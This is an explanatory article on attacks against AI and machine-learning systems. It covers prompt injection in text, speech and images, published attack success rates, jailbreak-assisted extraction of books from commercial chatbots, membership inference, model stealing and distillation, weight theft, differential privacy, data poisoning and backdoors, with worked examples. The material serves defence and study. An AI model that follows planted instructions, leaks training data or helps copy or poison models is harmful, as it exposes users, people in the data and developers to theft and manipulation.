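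Someone can express the same request in unlimited ways by rewording it, translating it, encoding it or adding meaningless characters. Training covers only a finite number of these versions, so a model that behaves well on them may still behave badly on others.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared calculation can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions about refusals, tools and stored memories depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding. The narrowest version of this definition doesn't cover the job application, because a CV with a hidden instruction has different contents from the same CV without it, and a model could treat the two differently and still satisfy the definition. Covering the CV requires a broader version, which the theorem allows, where two texts count as equivalent whenever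 they agree on everything relevant to the job.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

Pant and colleagues' proof shows that training can't certify a model's behaviour on a new wording. They go too far in the last step, where they infer from this that the model does behave differently on the new wording. A model might treat every rewording alike even if no one can prove it, and a model without a guarantee can still have a very low failure rate.

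An error of 1% can't be assumed for attacks, because the formula averages over typical texts and an attacker picks texts that resemble trusted ones. Pant and colleagues therefore give a second bound, in which TV is the smallest value that an attacker with a given budget and message length can achieve. They expect this value to fall as budgets grow, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem also assumes that the model's internal states for the bank's text overlap with those for customers' text. The embeddings at the start of the calculation certainly overlap, because banks and customers use many of the same words. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts (the standing instructions that developers write) with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. In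 later layers, though, the state for a word also reflects its position and the words before it. Two occurrences of "refund" then have different states, and a model could in principle keep everything from the bank in one region and everything from customers in another. The paper assumes, without showing it, that this doesn't happen.

As evidence, Pant and colleagues measured how far apart the internal states for trusted and untrusted text were in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using 300 samples of each. The maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance, rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. This shows that the model partly separates the two kinds of text, but not that their states overlap. The measure doesn't convert into total variation (TV), and two groups of states can be close together without sharing any. Some of the distance may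 also come from style and subject rather than origin, because the trusted samples were system prompts and the untrusted ones were chat messages.

The test of real behaviour is also weak support. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, another small model, both refused all five of the well-known kinds of injection tried on them. The attacks did change the length and wording of the replies, but this only confirms that untrusted text influences the output, which was never in doubt.

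The theorem does not cover some designs. A system could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks that communicate only in restricted ways. It could block attention from untrusted text to the positions where decisions form. Or it could leave decisions to ordinary code, such as the bank's rule that refunds above £100 need an employee's approval. The theorem is therefore most useful for deciding where to put a defence that must never fail. David C reaches the same conclusion about where such a defence belongs, though he would probably find Pant and colleagues' comparison with buffer overflows too hopeful. They note that programmers needed about thirty years and several layers of protection to bring buffer overflows under control.

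### Building separation into the model

Researchers who want to improve the model itself have tried three main approaches.

The simplest defense is to mark the data. The software puts untrusted text between tags, or alters it in some consistent way, and uses the prompt to tell the model that the marked text is only material to process. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2024 that this kind of marking reduced the success rate of indirect injections in their tests from more than 50% to less than 2%. Tags are weaker if an attacker can type them too, since a forged closing tag makes the rest of the untrusted text look like instructions. The software can remove such tags from incoming text, but it can't remove every phrase that might have a similar effect.

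Developers can also fine-tune a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text it receives. The system prompt is typically at the top, followed by the user, then documents and web pages. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the correct response follows the higher-ranked source. The model learns this ranking only as a tendency.

ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues, changes the embeddings so that a word in a customer's email enters the model as different numbers from the same word in the bank's instructions. For each word of data, it splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). This 90-degree rotation preserves the distances and angles between data words, so the model can reuse what it has learned about their meaning, but it puts each word as data at right angles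 to the same word as an instruction. The software chooses which words to rotate based on where they came from, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by typing a tag.

Zverev and colleagues applied ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of them attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. ASIDE raised the score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, usually with little effect on the quality of the answers.

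The method also reduced the success of indirect injections, averaged over the models:

| Collection of attacks | Ordinary model, with data marked | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar kinds | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar kinds | 45% | 36% |

The ordinary models already had markers around the data and a prompt explaining them, so the table shows the effect of adding ASIDE to marking. An earlier method, which added a learned list of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating it, made almost no difference on these tests.

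Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for, which seems generous. ASIDE gives the model a reliable label for each word's source, but the customer's words still enter the same weighted sum as the bank's, and only training determines what the model does with the label. An injection rate of 36% is hard to reconcile with enforced separation, since a processor that enforces it always refuses to execute memory marked as data.

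ASIDE was tested on standard collections of attacks, not against attackers who had studied the method. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have bypassed even mechanisms that had stopped every attack in their developers' tests.

More training on attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. One danger is that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. This fits the earlier calculation, in which testers made quick progress only if each repair stopped a whole family of attacks.

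### Spoken instructions and instructions in pictures

Voice assistants followed unwanted spoken instructions before language models were common. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor spoke the phrase that wakes Google's voice assistant and then asked it about a hamburger. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article on that hamburger, which pranksters were rewriting. Google soon stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, but Burger King evaded the block with a new recording.

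The speakers recognised the words correctly but didn't detect that they came from a television. A request made through a web form is normally tied to an account, because the customer has logged in. Sound in a room comes with no such identification, unless the assistant also tries to recognise the person's voice. Spoken commands can also be hidden, like white text on a white page. Later in 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China gave commands to several voice assistants at frequencies that people can't hear. Those assistants could do only a limited number of things, whereas an agent that passes speech to a language model accepts many more phrasings and may have more tools.

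Text in an image can be in plain view or almost invisible. In October 2023, shortly after ChatGPT began accepting images, the engineer Riley Goodside posted a picture that looked like a blank white square. It contained instructions in slightly off-white text, which the model followed, not to describe the text and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop instead. A filter that searches an email for suspicious phrases would miss this attack because the words exist only as pixels.

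Images matter more now that some agents operate a computer by receiving screenshots and responding with mouse movements and keystrokes. Anyone who can place an advert or a comment on a page can put text in front of such an agent. Dziemian and colleagues built eight scenarios of this kind, including booking systems and approval pages, and planted text in places such as sidebars and adverts.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's tests of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. On a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When attackers had 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

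### How often do injections succeed?

Dziemian and colleagues ran a large public competition to attack AI models with the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers, and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to meet the scenario's conditions, which normally included making the model take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

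The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action to cause. But they couldn't continue the attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single exchange, but skilled attackers could well exceed an average across all participants. The number of successful attacks rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

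Even if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports rates for several numbers of attempts. (A successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The main results for Fable 5.1, without safeguards designed specifically against injection, are:

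| Test | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected from Gray Swan's competitions | 1 | 0.1% success |
| The same | 10 | 0.7% success |
| The same | 15 | 1.0% success |
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Graphical interface, automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
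| Web browser, attacks made for an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |

The same model has an injection rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the test. The tests in the first three rows used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that people wrote against other models. For the two coding rows, Gray Swan trained the attacking program on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. Anthropic considers the stronger version much more capable than a realistic opponent, but plans to make it the main coding test from now on. Few real attackers can practice on an exact copy of their target, but one who buys the same widely used coding assistant as the victim comes fairly close.

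In February's figures, the graphical interface was the weak point and coding looked secure. By September, coding was the weaker of the two, partly because the models had changed and partly because Gray Swan had built a better attacker. An attack success rate of zero may therefore mean only that the attacks tried so far were too weak.

The coding figures are also complicated by Anthropic's filters, which look for dangerous hacking requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filters handed over about 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the filters may have removed the most effective attacks from Fable 5.1's group. The filters, meant to prevent misuse by hackers, also increased exposure to injections. Detectors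 that inspect incoming material for injections lowered the overall success rate of attacks from 56.87% to 12.80%, although at least one attack still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

On the fixed set of attacks, all the Claude models tested did better than the models from other companies. The best of the others, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and omitted models that participants had attacked in recent competitions, on the grounds that attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. That reason is fair, but the omission leaves fewer models to compare.

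Averages across the industry are higher. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes some older and smaller models, reports that 19.6% of attack runs succeeded when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when scored by simpler automatic checks. The planted text also interfered with ordinary tasks. According to the language model judge, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service may therefore not need the model to follow the planted instruction.

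Trying 200 versions of an attack on one bank might attract attention, which is why David C recommends logging failed actions. But an attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. An attack that works only 0.1% of the time would still compromise one of those inboxes on average.

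## What can be stolen from a trained model?

If a customer asks a bank's website for someone else's complaint, the site should refuse, because ordinary code checks who owns the record. The bank can't apply that check inside a model trained on old complaints. Training mixes the influence of all the complaints into one set of weights, and nobody can identify the part that came from a particular complaint and restrict access to it. The model loses most of the text it learned from but keeps traces, and an ordinary question may reveal some of them.

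A database reveals little beyond the records someone asks for, but every reply from a model is a sample of its behaviour, which is what the developer paid for. Someone who collects enough samples can build a copy of the model using only queries that the developer allows and charges for.

Neelou's word for all of this is exfiltration. An attacker may want to find out whether a record was in the training data, recover the text itself, copy what the model does, or take the file of weights. (An assistant can also leak its users' files and messages, but that depends mostly on what the surrounding system lets it reach.)

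### Was a particular record in the training data?

Suppose the bank trains a model only on complaints from customers who fell behind on their mortgages. Anyone who can establish that Mrs Jones's complaint was in the training data learns that she fell behind on hers, even without reading the complaint. Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference.

Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about them than about similar examples it was not trained on. But high confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because any model will be confident about a complaint in standard wording. A model may also have low confidence about a very unusual complaint even if it was trained on it. The attacker therefore needs to know how confident the model would have been without training on the record.

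*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Reza Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the attack, estimated this with shadow models. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, some with the record and some without it, and compares their outputs. Suppose the imitations trained on Mrs Jones's complaint give the correct category a probability of about 0.95, and the others about 0.80. If the bank's model gives 0.94, her complaint was probably in the training data. If both groups had given 0.95, the same answer from the bank's model would not show whether her complaint was included.

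A stronger version, LiRA, turns the comparison into a ratio:

Λ = P(score | record in the training data) / P(score | record not in it)

The attacker estimates both probabilities from the imitations and guesses "in" when the ratio is high enough. Against a language model this takes a lot of compute, because each imitation is another language model to train. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the attack on models of up to a billion weights, with more than 20 billion tokens of training text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member of the training data higher than a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Attacks that skip the imitations need less compute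 but did little better than chance.

Large language models resist the attack partly because their training datasets are enormous and they train on each text only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. This protects the bank less than its supplier, because if the bank fine-tunes the model repeatedly on a few thousand complaints, each complaint will have a stronger effect. An average such as AUC can also hide a minority of unusual records that are easy to identify. Someone who wants to know whether a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, was used in training can combine weak signals from many texts.

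### Recovering the training text

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT. The longest passage they extracted was just over 4,000 characters.

Later work has mostly used books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the printed text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

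p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Even if the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, no passage reached a trillionth of that threshold, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

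Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which it had trained. The share varied hugely between books, so a low average is little reassurance to the owner of any particular text. The model had memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984*. About 91% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% lay in passages with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author sued Meta, the figure was below 0.4% on every model tested.

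Commercial chatbots are harder to test. Their developers train them to refuse such requests, filter their output and don't reveal the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long passages from four of them in August and September 2025. These were the best runs for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the novel recovered almost word for word | Longest passage | Cost of the queries |
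|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied without it. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, and the procedure recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. The developers had 90 days' notice before publication, after which the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, but the results show how much the safeguards of 2025 let through. Fine-tuning can also get past such safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to make commercial models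 reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

A famous novel is one of the easiest texts to extract from a model, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A complaint that appears once in the training data is much less likely to come out whole, but one line is enough for a thief if it contains an account number.

### Memorised or merely predictable?

A model can complete a letter's "Thank you for your" with "patience in this matter" without having trained on that letter. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often such predictions are mistaken for memorization. OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, produced the correct next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. The rate for comparable passages it had not trained on was about a quarter of that, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions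 were lucky predictions.

Their remedy is to compare each suspected passage with N similar passages that the model can't have seen, and to calculate

p̂ = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The score is usually the probability that the model produces the passage. If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect, p̂ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the researcher has set the limit at 1%, the passage counts as memorised. The test is less reliable the more the unseen passages differ from the suspect ones. A high p̂ doesn't rule out memorisation, since the model may have memorised the passage even if this prompt fails to elicit it.

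For Llama 3.1 70B and books, a comparison of this sort put the threshold for 50 tokens as low as 10⁻²⁷, so the model can contain clear evidence of a passage that no attacker would ever see by asking for it. Cooper and Swanberg's group would call a text extractable only if the model has memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. That is the right measure for the bank's chatbot, but it is too lenient if someone steals the weights, because a thief who already suspects what a complaint said can calculate the probability of that text directly, without waiting for the model to produce it.

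### Solving for the weights

An attacker can sometimes calculate a small model's weights from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this for services that let customers train a model on the provider's computers and charge others for its predictions.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models they attacked. Like the simple receipt checker, it works out a weighted total, w·x + b, but it then squeezes the total into a probability:

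p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The squeezing is reversible. Taking the logarithm of the odds recovers the total:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Suppose a bank's model estimates from two inputs how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. The attacker doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b, and sends three queries:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model's answer, p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b |
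| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | w₂ + b |

The first answer gives b = −1. Adding 1 to each of the other totals then gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The attacker now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for predictions. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover it. For a fraud detector with 30 features, that is 31 queries.

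The attacks on real services needed more queries but were still cheap. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's, then copied them through the public interface. Copying one logistic model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price Google had announced for such services, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack would have cost about 74 cents. Solving equations doesn't work on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the researchers copied those by using the confidence scores to recognise which branch an input had reached.

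Equation-solving also worked on small neural networks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out that the attacker must already know the architecture to work out which equations to write down.

A good copy also helps the attacker manipulate the original model, because the attacker can compute an adversarial example on the copy in private and send the bank only the finished image.

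### Copying by imitation

Nobody solves equations for a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. Instead, a copier sends it a large number of prompts, records the replies, and trains another model to give similar ones. The training formula from the complaints example still applies, except that the other model's replies take the place of the right answers:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ( g_φ(xᵢ), f_θ(xᵢ) )

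Here f_θ is the original model and g_φ is the copy. The copy has different weights and possibly a different design, and it resembles the original only in the areas the prompts covered. Copying a model this way is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,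 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Most of the individual prompts would have looked innocent. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for an expert analysis of data with the reasoning laid out, which a bank might easily make too. Tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the copying.

The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its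 Claude models* reports. (The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.)

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and FBI made similar allegations that month in a joint advisory (2026), adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named. The advisory describes copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

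Public replies to the accusations mostly dispute the accusers' motives and how they label distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and attributed the accusation against Alibaba to "technological hegemony anxiety". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

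Tian has a point about the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge about false accounts. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched particular employees. It also says that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the same post to argue that the findings strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. The post includes no measurement of how much the copied answers improved anyone's model, which readers would need to judge the damage.

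The agencies' advisory contains at least one error or instance of loose wording. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The claim that large-scale copying took place still seems well supported, though it is much less certain how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models.

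Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the February accusation in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The AI companies' complaint resembles the one authors make against them, except that an author can sometimes show a page of copied text, while a distilled model may share no sentences with the original.

### Taking the file

An attacker who breaks into the developer's computers can copy the weights directly, without querying the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. With the file, the thief can run the model without any limits or outside filters, train away its refusals, and calculate gradients and probabilities exactly. The developer can't make the stolen copy useless, as it could a stolen password by changing it.

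RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known analysis of this risk in 2024. It calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to steal them. The report estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security.

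Most of these attacks would be familiar to anyone who protects a database. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists RAND's nine categories of attack, and the first two are running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw, and misusing existing login details. The attacker exploits the conventional software and the people around the model. The break-in doesn't depend on the model having learned its behaviour, but that learning does change how much the file containing its weights is worth.

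A thief may not need to break into a system to get a model's weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum.

The large size of the weights file helps the defender a little. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying 140 gigabytes takes 16 days, which gives staff time to notice. This limit has little effect on a service that returns text, but it inconveniences engineers who need to move the model between data centres. A bank that fine-tunes a freely downloadable model on customer complaints has less to lose, because the thief gains only what the bank added, but that addition contains traces of the complaints.

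### Limiting what training leaves behind

The strongest protection for training data is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains Mrs Jones's complaint. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

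P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S )

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε is zero, the complaint has no effect and the model can't learn from it. A small ε means any model the bank ends up with would have been nearly as likely without Mrs Jones.

This puts a ceiling on membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every other complaint in the dataset and thinks the odds that hers is included are even. After seeing the trained model, the attacker multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. The guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

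e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 1 that is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. For ε = 0.1 it is 52.5%, barely better than chance, but it rises to 95% for ε = 3 and 99.97% for ε = 8. These are upper limits, and real attacks usually do worse. The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, so it holds after any number of queries and even if the file is stolen.

To train a network this way, the program calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, sums all the gradients and adds random noise. The shortening limits how much one complaint can change the weights, and the noise hides the change that remains. This usually gives a slightly weaker guarantee, in which a small extra probability δ lets the ratio exceed e^ε.

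The method reduces accuracy and requires more computing time. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The noise also reduces accuracy most on rare cases. If only six customers complained about a certain kind of pension transfer, a private model will probably learn nothing about it.

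The bank also has to decide what counts as one record. If Mrs Jones sent ten emails and the guarantee covers each email with an ε of 1, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 10, and the ceiling on guessing rises to 99.995%. The bank should therefore apply the guarantee to all of a customer's emails together, which takes more noise. Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model's function, since a private model answers queries like any other.

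Deduplication, or removing repeated text before training, is much cheaper. It helps because models memorise repeated passages far more readily than others. Microsoft didn't train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but in 2025 tests Cooper and colleagues still extracted passages that one such book quoted from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Those passages were presumably elsewhere in Phi 4's training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models produced memorised text about ten times less often when their training data had been deduplicated.

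Deduplication offers no guarantee, because a model may still memorise a text that occurs once, and near-copies are hard to catch. In an email thread, for example, each reply may quote the earlier messages with slightly different line breaks. Deduplication can also remove repetition the bank wants, such as the standard wording of its refund policy. For account numbers, it is simpler to delete them before training and have ordinary code look them up when the assistant needs them.

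### Limiting what the answers give away

Query limits prevent copying only if copying takes more queries than honest use. They can't protect a logistic model with 30 features, which can be copied with 31 queries, because a shop checking its customers' payments might send that many in a morning.

Distillation takes millions of exchanges, but the copiers spread them across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, and its June figures to about 1,160. Plenty of honest customers use a chatbot that much over a few months, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would block them too. (The campaign reported in September was more conspicuous, with nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each.) Developers have to look for patterns across accounts instead, and the agencies want them to share information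 with cloud providers and one another. Customers lose some privacy as a result. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes the copiers had exploited most.

A developer can also return less detail. If the two-input fraud model rounded its answers to one decimal place, the three queries would return 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the attacker would calculate b = −0.85 and w = (1.69, 3.04). These values would give the attacker a rough copy of the model, which further queries would improve.

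The bank could go further and have the model return only "fraud" or "not fraud", with the cutoff at a probability of one half. The attacker would then search for the points where the answer changes. With x₂ held at zero and x₁ between 0 and 1, each query halves the range that contains the change, so ten queries place it at 0.5 to within a thousandth. Another ten, with x₁ held at zero, place it at 0.333 on the x₂ axis. These two points determine the dividing line, 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 1, and the copy will give the same verdicts as the original, although the attacker still doesn't know the probabilities. In experiments on more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without confidence scores, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. Meanwhile, the bank's own staff would lose the scores they use to decide which payments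 to check first.

Users of a language model need its detailed answers, so the developer can withhold less from someone trying to copy it. The developer can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

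The agencies also recommend a more aggressive measure: when a developer suspects copying, it should subtly alter the replies to make them less useful as training data. This requires the developer to suspect the right people. Anthropic's signs of distillation include a very high volume of requests on a narrow subject, with a highly repetitive structure. A bank that puts every complaint through the same standing instructions fits that description fairly well. If its supplier mistook this for copying, the bank's customers would get slightly worse answers without being told why.

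## How can a dataset or model be infected before it is used?

A developer who doctors its replies to a suspected copier is changing the copier's program by changing the data it learns from. Attackers can do the same to a bank. If the bank trains a model on complaints, everyone who writes one has a small say in how the model behaves, and a few may use it dishonestly. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A supplier who trains the model, or someone who can alter the finished file, has more direct ways to infect it. (Planting false entries in the notes that a running assistant keeps is a different attack, because it leaves the weights alone.)

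### Twenty-five false records

Suppose the bank gives each incoming email a score from 0 to 10 for how closely it resembles known scams. A very simple filter learns where to draw the line from past emails that people have labelled. It takes the average score of the harmless ones and the average of the harmful ones, and blocks everything above the midpoint. With 100 harmless records that average 2 and harmful ones that average 8, the threshold is

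(2 + 8) / 2 = 5

An attacker now sends 25 emails that score 10 and gets them into the records as harmless, perhaps by marking them "not a scam" from accounts opened for the purpose. The harmless average becomes

(100 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 3.6

and the threshold moves to (3.6 + 8) / 2 = 5.8. A scam that scores 5.5, which the filter used to block, now gets through. Nobody touched the code, and the routine that computes the averages did exactly what its programmer intended.

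An ordinary range check helps a little. If the scale had no upper limit, one false record at 164 would have moved the average as far as all 25 did, so the check forces the attacker to supply more of them. Using the median instead of the average would help more, because the middle value of the 125 records would still be genuine.

More data also protects this filter. With 10,000 genuine harmless records instead of 100, the same 25 false ones would raise the threshold by only 0.01. For larger models, though, a poison's share of the data is a poor measure of its effect.

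### Backdoors

The bank could discover the damage to its filter by testing it on emails whose labels it trusts, because the filter now misclassifies every email that scores between 5 and 5.8. A backdoor is harder to discover because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that training data can infect a model, using networks they called BadNets. They trained one to recognise American road signs on a dataset in which some stop signs had a small sticker and were labelled as speed limit signs. The network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. When they retrained it for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

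The email filter has a single number to adjust, so the false records have to outweigh the true ones to shift it. But a network with millions of weights can learn a separate rule for pictures with a sticker. Clean pictures have no stickers, so training on more of them does little to correct that rule.

### About 250 documents

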